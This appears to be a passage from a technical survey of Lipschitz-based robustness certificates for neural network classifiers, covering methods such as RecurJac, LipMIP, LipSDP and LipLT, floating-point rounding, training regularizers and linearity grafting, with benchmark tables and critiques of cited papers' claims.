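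RecurJac takes the same inputs as Fast-Lip and, like Fast-Lip, returns an interval for each gradient entry. It works for any activation function whose slope lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, including sigmoid and tanh. For a network with L layers, it needs at most L times as much computation as Fast-Lip. Zhang and colleagues report that RecurJac took 10.5 seconds on one core to bound one local Lipschitz constant of a ten-layer CIFAR network, while the non-recursive baseline took 2.4 seconds. Versions that start from the input instead of the output sometimes gave tighter bounds but took one to five hours.

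On adversarially trained MNIST networks, RecurJac raised the average certified radius in the max norm, measured against the runner-up class, from 0.096 to 0.116 with three layers and from 0.042 to 0.074 with four. As the ball grew, RecurJac's local bound leveled off at a value that holds for all inputs. That value was still orders of magnitude below the layer-product bound.

*RecurJac* also improves the step from slope to certificate. The original theorem applies the steepest slope in the whole ball from the very start of the path. But a perturbed input at distance t from x has only passed through the ball of radius t, so the margin can have fallen by at most

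∫₀ᴿ L_j(t) dt ≤ R · L_j(R).

The certificate becomes the largest R for which this integral stays below the margin. Zhang and colleagues use 30 steps to approximate the integral, overestimating it slightly so that the certificate remains valid. In the two-unit example, integrating the slope bound raises the certificate from 0.275 to about 0.296, which is more than the exact local constant gives without the integral.

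*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) improves on RecurJac where signs are uncertain. Suppose a gradient entry Y lies between −1 and 1 and is multiplied by an uncertain slope between 0 and 1. An interval bound allows a product of up to 1 whatever Y is. The linear upper bound (Y + 1)/2 is also valid and falls to 0 at Y = −1. Because this bound still contains Y, the algorithm can substitute the neighboring layer's expression for Y and keep track of the dependence. The algorithm again takes the weights and a region around x and returns a local bound. It makes passes through the layers without searching over activation patterns. RecurJac is a special case with looser relaxations.

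### Exact local constants

Jordan and Dimakis compute the local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network exactly. Their method, LipMIP, uses mixed-integer programming, which optimizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each uncertain ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Linear constraints tie this variable to the sign of the unit's input, and the variable switches the unit's contribution to the gradient on or off. The solver searches over inputs and activation patterns together for the largest gradient norm.

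The one-feature margin g(t) = ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(−t − 1), plus a constant, shows how LipMIP can give a tighter bound than Fast-Lip. One unit is active only when t > 1 and the other only when t < −1. Each contributes a slope of 1, so the steepest slope is 1. On a ball that contains both kinks, Fast-Lip treats the units as independent and returns 2. LipMIP's constraints rule out both units being active at once, so it returns 1.

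The method takes the weights and a region with flat sides, such as a max-norm ball. Jordan and Dimakis present it for the 1-norm and the max norm, which linear constraints can express. The running time is exponential in the worst case, though solvers usually finish much sooner. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the local constant with a nontrivial guarantee on all ReLU networks. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) formulates the problem with quadratic terms instead. Its programs give lower and upper bounds, and it states conditions under which both equal the exact constant.

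### Global bounds that improve on the layer product

The layer-product bound is attained only if the direction that one layer amplifies most passes through the activation functions and arrives in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. Luo and colleagues describe a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman showing that, if these directions were random and independent, each hidden layer of a very wide network would reduce the bound by a factor of about π. With nine hidden layers, the constant would be some 30,000 times smaller than the product. The directions in a trained network aren't independent, so dividing by π at every layer doesn't give a proved bound.

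LipSDP, a 2019 method by Fazlyab and other coauthors, proves a smaller constant by using constraints on how each unit responds. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δz_i be the resulting change in the input to unit i, Δa_i the change in its output, and Δh the change in the network's output. A ReLU never reverses a change or enlarges it, so

Δa_i (Δz_i − Δa_i) ≥ 0.

For one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for nonnegative multipliers T_i and the smallest number ρ such that

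ρ‖Δx‖₂² − ‖Δh‖₂² ≥ 2 Σ_i T_i Δa_i (Δz_i − Δa_i)

for every Δx and every vector of Δa_i. The right-hand side is never negative for a real ReLU, so ‖Δh‖₂ is at most √ρ ‖Δx‖₂. Both sides are quadratic, which turns the condition into a requirement on the eigenvalues of a matrix. Finding the smallest ρ under such a requirement is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with standard solvers.

The inputs are the weight matrices and the range of the activation's slope. The output is a global Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm, and using the difference of two output rows gives the cross-Lipschitz constant directly. Fazlyab and colleagues say that these programs are still limited to small networks, even with techniques that exploit the layered structure.

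In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute a local bound using multipliers that describe ReLUs more closely, and derive a test that can confirm the bound is exact. Their programs are also intractable for practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

LipLT, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues from 2023, gives up some accuracy for speed. It splits each ReLU into a linear part and a remainder:

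ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The remainder has a Lipschitz constant of ½ instead of 1. For one hidden layer with weight matrices W and G, the network G · ReLU(Wx) becomes ½GWx plus a remainder, and its constant is at most

½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖.

This bound never exceeds the layer product ‖G‖‖W‖, because ‖GW‖ is at most ‖G‖‖W‖. For the two canceling units discussed earlier, GW = 0 and the bound is 1, while the layer product is 2. With one hidden layer, the improvement is at most this factor of two, because the bound's second term is always half the layer product. In deeper networks, LipLT repeats the split and can account for interactions between several layers.

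LipLT needs only the weights and the slope range, and its bound holds for all inputs. Fazlyab and colleagues report that, in practice, it requires computation comparable to the layer product on graphics processors. The formula is also differentiable, so it can be used during training.

| Method | Where the bound holds | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Pair expansion | Ball around the input | Sum over pairs of hidden units |
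| Fast-Lip | Ball around the input | Matrix products with intervals |
| RecurJac | Ball around the input | Up to one Fast-Lip computation per layer |
| Jacobian bound propagation | Region around the input | Linear bounds passed through the layers |
| LipMIP | Chosen region, exact | Integer program, exponential in the worst case |
| LipSDP | All inputs | Semidefinite program |
| LipLT | All inputs | Norms of products of weight matrices |

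### Sampled estimates

A certificate divides by the slope bound, so underestimating the slope makes the certified radius too large. CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, carries this risk because it estimates the local Lipschitz constant L from samples. As Luo and colleagues explain, it draws random points from the ball in batches and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits these maxima with a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, using the type that has a finite upper limit. That limit is the estimate of L.

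CLEVER runs on large ImageNet classifiers. Its scores also look reasonable on small networks, but that doesn't validate its estimates of L. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* compared the scores with exact max-norm distances on MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. The average score was 0.043 for a two-layer network and 0.039 for a three-layer one, against exact averages of 0.078 and 0.068. A certificate computed from the exact L would usually be smaller than the true distance, so a score can use an L that is too small and still fall below that distance. Scores for individual images can also be too high even when the average is below the exact one.

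The gradient-masking objection to CLEVER is that a network may have near-zero gradients almost everywhere and still change its prediction nearby. For example, two ReLUs are enough to build a margin with one feature t that equals 1 up to t = 0.5, drops to −1 over a width of 0.00000001, and is flat afterwards. If we draw half a million random points between −1 and 1, the chance that any lands on the drop is about 1 in 400. If none does, every sampled gradient is zero and the score equals its cap, the ball's radius of 1, although the true distance is about 0.5.

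Fitting a distribution doesn't help when all the observed maxima are zero. For this margin, Fast-Lip proves that both ReLUs stay inactive at any radius below 0.5, so it certifies nearly the full distance. At larger radii, its slope bound includes the drop.

### Matrix norms from below

An algorithm with a valid proof can still produce an invalid bound if it computes the norm of a weight matrix inaccurately. The layer-product bound and LipLT both need the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector's Euclidean length. The usual method is power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a random vector, gradually turning it towards the direction of greatest stretch. Luo and colleagues give an error proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)^T after T steps, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest and second-largest singular values, so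 convergence is slow when the two are nearly equal.

Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping early underestimates it. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of ten layers, the product of the estimates is almost 10% too low and the claimed radius is about 11% too large. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) therefore uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

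Gram iteration repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its transpose and, after k multiplications, takes the 2^k-th root of the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2, whose spectral norm is 3, the first three values are 3.61, 3.14 and 3.01. In exact arithmetic, each value is an upper bound on the spectral norm.

### Floating-point rounding

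Proofs of robustness usually assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. Rounding can make a network's outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. Murray points out that the network as run on a computer is therefore not Lipschitz.

He tested whether the slack in Lipschitz certificates is large enough to cover these errors. The certifier he examined uses exact fractions and a formally verified implementation, so any failure had to come from the network's own arithmetic. For each of three image classifiers, he found 30 inputs certified at tiny radii, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, for which a nearby input received a different label. At the standard radii, an attack on the certified test images found no such failure in these ordinarily trained networks.

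An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors invalidate certificates at ordinary radii. Murray added a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted its effect at the output. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave rounding errors that the subtraction doesn't remove. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. An adversarial attack then found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. Similar changes led to 204 refuted certificates on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates issued. The attack can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

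Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball. The margin must exceed L · ε plus this second bound. He also tracks rounding when calculating the matrix norms. The check takes milliseconds per input and rejects every certificate that the attacks had refuted. It reduces certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measurements made before deployment recover most of the loss. He proved the theory in a proof assistant, but the Python program used in the experiments is not verified.

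The theory requires activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU. This excludes smooth functions such as sigmoid, tanh and softplus, so the certificates that Hein and Andriushchenko computed for softplus networks still assume exact real arithmetic.

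## Regularizers that make the slope certificate larger

A certificate grows when the margin rises or the slope bound falls. Cross-entropy training already raises margins, so researchers add a second loss term to reduce slopes. The earliest such term reduces slopes only at the training points, and the certificate is calculated separately. Later methods include a proven slope bound or the certified radius itself in the loss.

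### The cross-Lipschitz penalty

Hein and Andriushchenko add λ times the following quantity to the average cross-entropy loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty:

Ω(f) = 1/(n m²) · Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k ‖∇f_j(x_i) − ∇f_k(x_i)‖₂².

Here x_1, …, x_n are the training points, m is the number of classes, and j and k each run over all classes. The penalty is zero only if all scores have the same gradient at every training point. At each training point, the double sum over classes equals 2m times the sum of the m gradients' squared distances from their average, so software can compute it from the m gradients without a separate calculation for each pair.

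Adding the same function to every score changes neither the cross-entropy loss nor the penalty Ω. In the earlier two-unit example, Ω is about 0.455 at the input (0.3, −0.3), and it stays the same if we add 10x_1 to both scores. A penalty on each score's own squared gradient, averaged over the two classes, would rise from 0.455 to about 110, and training would then shrink a shared term that has no effect on any prediction. Hein and Andriushchenko call this invariance the main difference between their method and Parseval networks.

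For kernel classifiers, the training problem is convex, so a standard optimizer can approach the global minimum. Each score and its gradient at a training point are linear in the trained weights. The squared length of a linear expression is convex, and the cross-entropy loss is convex in the scores. In a neural network, the gradient contains products of weights from different layers, so the problem is no longer convex.

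The penalty lowers slopes only at the training points, but the theorem needs a bound on slopes throughout a ball around each point. With training points at t = 0 and t = 2, the earlier margin that falls from 1 to −1 between t = 0.9 and t = 1.1 has a local certificate of 0.9 at t = 0. If the same fall is centered at t = 0.2, that certificate is only 0.1. The margin is flat at both training points in both cases, so the penalty is zero for both classifiers and does not favor the first.

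The penalty also takes an average, whereas the theorem uses the worst case. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs of distinct classes, and only 18 of them include the predicted class. The other 72 compare two other classes, whose difference does not enter the certificate at that input. Hein and Andriushchenko present the penalty as a proxy for the quantity in the theorem, so only experiments can show whether it enlarges the certificates.

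### The 2017 experiments

Hein and Andriushchenko compared the penalty with weight decay and dropout on the same kind of softplus network as in their test of global and local certificates. For each method, they tried two learning rates and four regularization strengths. They trained in three settings: on the original images, on randomly rotated and cropped images, and with adversarial training, in which attacked images replaced half of each batch. After training, they computed the local certificate for the 2-norm and ran an attack to get an upper bound on the true distance.

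The attack replaces each score with its linear approximation at the image and finds the smallest change that would bring the margin over a rival to zero while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. For the 2-norm, each pixel moves in proportion to its entry in the margin's gradient and stops if it reaches 0 or 1. Sorting the pixels by when they reach a limit makes it possible to compute this change in time proportional to d log d for d pixels. Because the true scores are not linear, the attack then uses a binary search over the targeted drop in the margin to find a point on the actual decision boundary.

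On MNIST, the cross-Lipschitz penalty gave larger certificates and larger attack upper bounds than weight decay or dropout, with similar or lower test error. Rotating and cropping the images did not make the networks more robust, but adversarial training raised both the certificates and the upper bounds. The results on CIFAR-10 were less clear. With augmented images, the penalty did well on test error and attack upper bounds, but its certificates were not significantly larger. Hein and Andriushchenko suspected that a network with one hidden layer was too weak for CIFAR-10.

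On a German traffic sign benchmark with 43 classes, dropout clearly had the lowest test error. Its attack upper bounds were similar to those of the cross-Lipschitz penalty, but weight decay and the penalty both had slightly larger certificates than dropout.

For kernel classifiers on MNIST, the penalty improved both test error and the upper bounds on robustness found by attack, compared with the standard kernel regularizer. In one example with neural networks, the attack needed a perturbation of length 1.2 to change the prediction for an image of a 1 when the network was trained with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. At 2.6 the image looked like something between a 1 and an 8, so the new label, 8, was defensible. Most of the other examples in the paper are less favorable to the networks. Hein and Andriushchenko judged that the altered images justified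 the new label for the kernel classifiers, but that the changes were still too small to justify it for any of the networks, including those with the penalty.

They also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The penalty raised the attack upper bounds by a factor of 2 to 3 over weight decay and dropout, but test error was slightly higher and training took about ten times as long. They had no certificate for a network of that depth. Part of the increase may come from a weaker attack rather than a more distant boundary, because the penalty shrinks the gradient that the attack relies on.

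### Larger linear regions

A ReLU network is linear on the region around x where no ReLU switches on or off, so its gradient is constant there. The gradient at x alone can therefore be enough to prove robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein based a training penalty on this fact.

Let z_k be the input to ReLU number k. Within the region z_k is linear, so the distance from x to the place where this ReLU would switch is |z_k(x)| / ‖∇z_k(x)‖_q. The smallest of these distances over all ReLUs is d_B, the distance to the edge of the region. The formula for linear classifiers gives the distance to the decision boundary, d_D, as the smallest value of g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖_q. No perturbation smaller than both can change the prediction, so min{d_B, d_D} is a certificate. If d_D is smaller, the certificate is exact, because the linear formula is valid all the way to the decision boundary.

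The penalty adds a term max(0, 1 − d/γ) for each of the nearest edges of the region and the nearest decision boundaries, where d is the distance to that edge or boundary and γ is a target distance. Each term is zero once d reaches γ. Training thus pushes both kinds of boundary away from the data, which directly increases the certified radius.

The certificate is often much smaller than the true distance because the proof covers only the linear region around the input, which ends where the first ReLU switches. For the margin g(t) = 1 − 2·ReLU(t − 0.2) at t = 0, the region ends at 0.2, so the certificate is 0.2, although the margin reaches zero only at t = 0.7. Moving the switch to 0.5 raises the certificate to 0.5 and the true distance to 1. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, at least one is likely to switch close to any given input, so the penalty has to account for the edges of the region.

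### Training on a local Lipschitz bound

A slope bound that holds across many linear regions avoids this limit, but it has to be quick enough to recompute at every training step. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) achieved this by making the layer-product bound local.

Huang and colleagues first bound the input of every ReLU over the ball, as Fast-Lip does. For each ReLU that stays inactive, they delete the matching row from the weight matrix before it and the matching column from the one after it. They then multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting rows or columns never raises a spectral norm, so this product is never larger than the layer-product bound.

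To let more units drop out, they also cap each ReLU at a learned threshold θ. A capped ReLU is constant when its input stays below 0 or above θ. For example, the score ReLU(3x_1) + ReLU(x_2) has a layer-product bound of √2 · 3 ≈ 4.24. If both units are capped and 3x_1 stays above the first unit's threshold throughout the ball, only the second unit can vary, and the local bound is 1.

Training then proceeds as follows for each image with label y:

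1. Compute the intervals, the reduced matrices and the local bound L over the ball of radius ε.
2. Add √2 · ε · L to every score except that of class y. No perturbation in the ball can do more damage to the margins than this.
3. Take the cross-entropy loss of these worst-case scores.
4. Add a sparsity loss, which for a unit with input between lb and ub is max(0, ub) + max(0, θ − lb). The first term is zero once the unit always outputs zero, the second once it always sits at its cap.

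Huang and colleagues report that training let them remove more than 45% of the rows and columns. On CIFAR-10, at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, certified accuracy was 54.3% with capped ReLUs and 60.7% with a capped version of MaxMin, an activation function that sorts two values in descending order. GloRo, an earlier method that trains with the global layer product, reached 58.4% in Fazlyab and colleagues' comparison. Changing the activation function therefore affected certified accuracy more than replacing the global bound with a local one.

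The reduced matrices differ from image to image, so the method must run power iteration anew for every image in every batch.

### Training on the certified radius

Fazlyab and colleagues include the certified radius in the loss. With a global Lipschitz constant L_j for each rival class j, the radius is r(x) = min over j ≠ c of g_j(x) / L_j.

A minimum responds only to the rival with the smallest ratio and has no derivative where two rivals tie. They replace it with a smooth version,

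r_t(x) = −(1/t) · log Σ_j exp(−t · g_j(x) / L_j),

which never exceeds r(x) and falls short of it by at most log(m − 1)/t for m classes. With ten classes and t = 20, that is a shortfall of at most 0.11. The training loss is the cross-entropy plus a term that decreases as r_t(x) grows, applied only to inputs that the network already classifies correctly.

The linear classifier from the first section had margins of 5 and 3 with constants of 5 and 1, so its two ratios are 1 and 3. With t = 1, the smooth radius is 0.87 and the true one is 1. About 88% of the gradient of the smooth radius goes to the rival with ratio 1, whose boundary is nearest. The cross-Lipschitz penalty does not give extra weight to the rival with the nearest boundary.

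The constants L_j come from LipLT. On the MNIST network that Fazlyab and colleagues trained this way, the LipLT bound on the score differences averaged 64, while the layer-product bound averaged 266. At radius 1.58, LipLT certified 63% of the test images and the layer-product bound certified barely 1%. Training tightened the LipLT bound, which was in the loss, but left the layer-product bound too loose to be usable.

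The table gives percentages of test images. Fazlyab and colleagues took the figures for earlier methods from the papers that presented them. The third column gives accuracy under a gradient attack at the stated radius.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, radius 1.58** | | | |
| Standard | 99.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |
| GloRo | 92.9 | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | 96.3 | 78.2 | 55.8 |
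| Fazlyab and colleagues | 96.3 | 88.0 | 63.4 |
| **CIFAR-10, radius 36/255** | | | |
| Standard | 87.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, MaxMin | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |
| Fazlyab and colleagues | 74.8 | 72.3 | 64.2 |
| **Tiny ImageNet, radius 36/255** | | | |
| Standard | 35.9 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| GloRo | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, MaxMin | 36.9 | 33.3 | 23.4 |
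| Fazlyab and colleagues | 24.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 |

Training on the radius gave the highest certified accuracy of these methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, its result is more than five points behind the state of the art in Fazlyab and colleagues' own table, though they describe it as on par. Its plain accuracy there is about twelve points below that of the standard network. With 200 classes, the method needs 19,900 pairwise constants. Fazlyab and colleagues list global constants and several hand-tuned settings among its limitations.

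On MNIST, almost 25 points still separate their accuracy under attack from their certified accuracy.

### Replacing ReLUs with straight lines

The methods so far shrink a bound by changing weights, whereas linearity grafting, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the activation functions. A ReLU is unstable if its input can take either sign within the ball. An incomplete verifier has to enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines, and the gap between the lines adds error to every later layer. Training can remove this error by replacing the ReLU with a linear function γz + ω, where z is its input and γ and ω are learned, because the verifier can represent a linear function exactly.

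Chen and colleagues chose ReLUs that were often unstable and seemed unimportant to the network's output. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, choose the ones that contribute most to the slope bound. They start from an adversarially trained network and compute lower and upper bounds, lb and ub, on each unit's input. They work backward from the last layer, scoring each unit by the maximum, over a sample of training images, of ub − lb times the absolute value of its largest weight to a selected unit in the next layer. They graft linear functions onto units that are often unstable and have high scores, then fine-tune the network with adversarial training.

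They also add a slope loss for the units that remain. The upper line around an unstable ReLU has slope s = ub/(ub − lb), which is near 0 if the unit is almost always inactive and near 1 if it is almost always active. The loss is meant to push s towards 0 or 1. But the printed formula, 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), is lowest at s = 0 and highest at s = 1, so it would favor only inactive units. Replacing 1 − s with 1 − 2s would give the behavior Han and Kim describe.

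They measured verified accuracy on the first 1,000 test images with a complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, limited to 300 seconds per image. The certificates therefore come from the verifier, not from ratios of margin to slope. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for max-norm perturbations of 2/255. Each cell gives accuracy, accuracy under attack and verified accuracy, in percent.

| Network | Adversarial training only | Grafting and slope loss |
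|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | 80.1 / 63.0 / 36.7 | 71.1 / 56.4 / 52.0 |
| ConvBig | 86.8 / 74.0 / 1.5 | 69.4 / 55.9 / 50.6 |
| ConvHuge | 89.6 / 74.1 / 0.2 | 68.9 / 55.8 / 51.4 |

The grafted networks withstood fewer attacks, but the verifier could prove robustness for many more images. For CNN-B, robust accuracy is between 36.7% and 63.0% for the original network and between 52.0% and 56.4% for the grafted one. Grafting narrowed this range but may have lowered the true robustness. On MNIST, the method did worse than the original form of grafting, with a verified accuracy of 81.8% compared with 95.3%.

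Han and Kim found that the local max-norm Lipschitz constant of CNN-B fell from 66 to 17. Their method of choosing units explains little of this drop. Grafting the lowest-scoring units instead of the highest-scoring ones gave a constant of 17.5 instead of 16.6, and verified accuracy of 51.7% instead of 52.0%, a difference of three images. Training that puts a verifier's bounds directly into the loss reached 58.3% verified accuracy at about the same plain accuracy, but took about 184 minutes. Grafting without the slope loss took 39 minutes and reached 51.6% verified accuracy.

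They claim that grafting a linear function with a slope of at most 1 onto unstable ReLUs never raises the local Lipschitz constant. This is false for the exact constant. The function ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t and has slope 1. Both ReLUs are unstable near t = 0, and replacing each with a line of slope 1 through the origin gives t − (−t) = 2t, which has slope 2. The claim holds for bounds like Fast-Lip's, which assume each unstable ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1. In this example, such a bound is already 2 before grafting, and fixing a slope between 0 and 1 cannot raise it. Grafting can therefore make a network easier to verify without making it less sensitive.

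### Does a penalized layer product become tight?

Every method above avoids or refines the global layer-product bound because it is far too loose. In *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (March 2026) agree that the bound is loose on ordinary networks, but claim that it becomes tight when training penalizes it. Their loss is the cross-entropy plus λ times the product of the norms of all weight matrices, and the resulting bound needs no further verification algorithm.

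They trace the looseness to three causes, each with a small example.

First, dead units can make the layer product much larger than the function's actual slope. The function ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x because the outer ReLU never receives a positive input, so its slope is zero, but its layer product is one million.

Biases, the constants added to each unit's input, can keep steep parts from coinciding. Take d ReLUs with input weight 1, output weights that alternate between −1 and 1, and biases 1, 2, 3 and so on. As the input increases, they switch on one after another and every second one cancels the slope of the one before, so the total slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The layer product ignores the biases and equals d.

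Badly conditioned matrices, which stretch some directions much more than others, can cancel each other out. If one layer multiplies two features by 10 and 1 and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, the two together leave the input unchanged, but the layer product is 10 × 1 = 10.

For linear networks, Kuang and colleagues prove that the penalty removes the third problem completely. If the product of the weight matrices has to be the identity, the layer product is smallest exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally, and it then equals 1, the true Lipschitz constant. The penalty can also remove dead units, since shrinking their weights doesn't change the network's output.

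In the example with biases, however, the penalty cannot make the bound tight without changing the function. In a network with one input feature and one hidden layer, a ReLU with input weight w and output weight a changes the slope of the output by |a||w| where it switches. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of |a||w| over all units is at most the layer product, so the layer product is at least the total change in slope along the line. The staircase in the example changes slope by 1 at each of d points, so any such network that represents it has a layer product of at least d. Even the function |t|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, requires a layer product of at least 2, because its slope goes from −1 to 1.

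Kuang and colleagues respond to the first two causes by changing the activation functions to ones, or groups of ones applied to the same input, whose combined slope is always as steep as the bound assumes. One example is the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1. Another is the pair (cos z, sin z), whose squared slopes add up to 1 for every z. A single absolute value unit represents |t| with a layer product of 1. Functions with many turns remain a problem for a single hidden layer, though deeper networks can build some of them by folding the line repeatedly.

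The sine and cosine pair has a further advantage in their account. Trigonometric identities allow a network to absorb the biases into the output weights, and Kuang and colleagues conclude that this rules out cancellations such as sin x + sin(x + π) = 0. The cancellation survives in another form, however. After absorption the same function reads sin x − sin x, with no biases, a true constant of 0 and a layer product of 2. Their theorem excludes this case by a separate condition, that the rows of the first weight matrix W are linearly independent. Under that condition, for one hidden layer, the true constant lies between the layer product P and

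P / (√2 · κ),

where κ is the condition number of W, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. A hidden layer with more units than input features can never meet the condition.

#### The experiments

To test how tight the layer product is, Kuang and colleagues compare it with a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. Starting from pairs of training points, they search for two inputs u and v that make ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖ as large as possible, and keep the largest ratio from 20 runs. Every such ratio is a lower bound, so the true constant lies between it and the layer product. Much of the earlier literature measured a Lipschitz bound's tightness only by how far it fell below the layer product.

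Their first test uses the Iris dataset, which has 150 flowers, four features and three classes, and a network with four hidden units.

| Iris network | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 179.21 | 5.84 |
| Steepest slope found | 105.74 | 5.84 |
| Lower bound from the theorem | 25.04 | 0.82 |

With the penalty, the layer product matches the steepest slope found, so it is essentially exact. The theorem does not explain this, because W did not become better conditioned on this network. Dividing the first row by the last gives a condition number of about 5 for W both with and without the penalty, so the guarantee was off by a factor of about 7 in each case.

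Their MNIST network has two hidden layers of 128 units with the sine and cosine pair, a depth the theorem does not cover. Here the penalty did move the singular values closer together, as the analysis of linear networks suggests. The layer product fell from 187 to 5.69, and the steepest slope found fell from 59 to 5.18. The bound is therefore at most 10% above the true constant, whereas without the penalty it could be up to 3.2 times the true constant. Test error fell slightly, from 1.70% to 1.41%.

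A lower Lipschitz constant enlarges certificates only if the margins do not shrink in proportion. The layer product fell by a factor of 33, but part of that drop came from smaller scores. Without the penalty, about 14% of test images were misclassified or lacked a certificate at radius 1/32. With the penalty, the share was 8% at radius 1/4 and 32% at radius 1/2. The radius at which about 86% of images are certified therefore grew by a factor between 8 and 16.

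A tight global constant also does not imply tight certificates. At radius 1/2, a 40-step gradient attack on the penalized network raised the error to only 4.9%, while the certificates did not cover 31.6% of images. Most images may lie where the network is much flatter than at its steepest point. Hein and Andriushchenko used local constants because global ones have this weakness.

Kuang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other activations and norms. The ratio in the table is the layer product divided by the steepest slope found.

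| MNIST network | Ratio without penalty | Ratio with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2-norm, sine and cosine | 3.18 | 1.10 |
| 2-norm, absolute value | not given | 1.02 |
| 2-norm, ReLU | not given | 1.08 |
| 1-norm, absolute value | 65 | 2.22 |
| max norm, absolute value | 83 | 3.39 |

Kuang and colleagues describe ReLU as having the loosest bounds. It has the largest layer product, 6.37, but its ratio of 1.08 is lower than that of the sine and cosine pair. The bound can therefore be tight in the 2-norm without the special activations, and Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that in deeper networks the effect comes mainly from the penalty. Despite its tight bound, ReLU certifies fewer images than the absolute value, leaving 46% uncovered at radius 1/2 compared with 22%.

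For the max norm the claim is much weaker. The penalty reduced the ratio from 83 to 3.4, but at radius 1/32 the certificates still failed to cover 83% of test images, while only 2.8% were already misclassified or had their predicted class changed by the attack. The search for steep pairs may have missed steeper ones, so the ratio may overstate the looseness.

Penalizing the sum of the individual spectral norms instead of their product also has this effect. Yoshida and Miyato proposed this penalty in 2017, and in the comparison by Kuang and colleagues it gave a layer product of 11.2 and a ratio of 1.22. Kuang and colleagues think the difference from their own method is small enough that tuning could change it. A penalty on the sum of squared weights left the layer product at 36 and the ratio at 2, which suggests that a penalty has to act on the largest singular values to make the bound tight.

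### The cost in capacity

The standard objection to penalizing the layer product is that it reduces capacity. Huang and colleagues argue that constraining a loose bound regularizes a network too strongly and lowers its accuracy, because the constraint also excludes smooth functions. In the calculation for |t|, for example, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a layer product of at most 1 can represent |t|/2 but not |t|.

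Kuang and colleagues reply that training can remove the looseness, so that the penalty ends up acting on the true constant. Their measurements support the first part of this reply, since the bound after training is close to the steepest slope found. But we would also expect a tight bound if the penalty had steered training away from every function for which the bound is loose, so measuring tightness after training cannot show whether the penalty has excluded useful functions.

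Accuracy is the better test. On MNIST, the penalized network was slightly more accurate than the unpenalized one. However, MNIST is an easy dataset, and the only other dataset tried was Iris, where the penalty corrected one error on a test set of 30 flowers.

They also compared a fixed limit on the layer product, which gave 98.5% test accuracy, with the same limit enforced through a semidefinite program, which gave 97.8%. They conclude that the semidefinite constraint is more restrictive. For a given ReLU network, though, the semidefinite bound is never larger than the layer product, so at the same limit it allows every network that the layer product allows. The networks limited by the layer product used absolute-value activations and those limited by the semidefinite program used ReLUs, which could account for the result.

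The loss of accuracy is easier to see at larger radii. On MNIST at radius 1.58, GloRo, which trains with the layer product, had lower plain and certified accuracy than training with the tighter LipLT bound. This fits the objection, although the two methods also use different loss functions. On CIFAR-10, GloRo had higher plain accuracy but lower certified accuracy. Both methods were at least ten points less accurate than the standard network there, so much of the drop is common to training for certificates with either bound. Kuang and colleagues report no results on CIFAR-10, which would be a harder test of a penalty on the layer product.

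## Certificates from bounded curvature

A slope certificate divides the margin by its steepest slope anywhere in a ball, even when the margin is much flatter at the input. A curvature certificate starts from the gradient at the input, which one backward pass computes exactly, and allows for how much that gradient could change on the way to the decision boundary. The curvature constant K limits this change, and a layer-by-layer calculation from the weights gives an upper bound on K.

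### The quadratic bound

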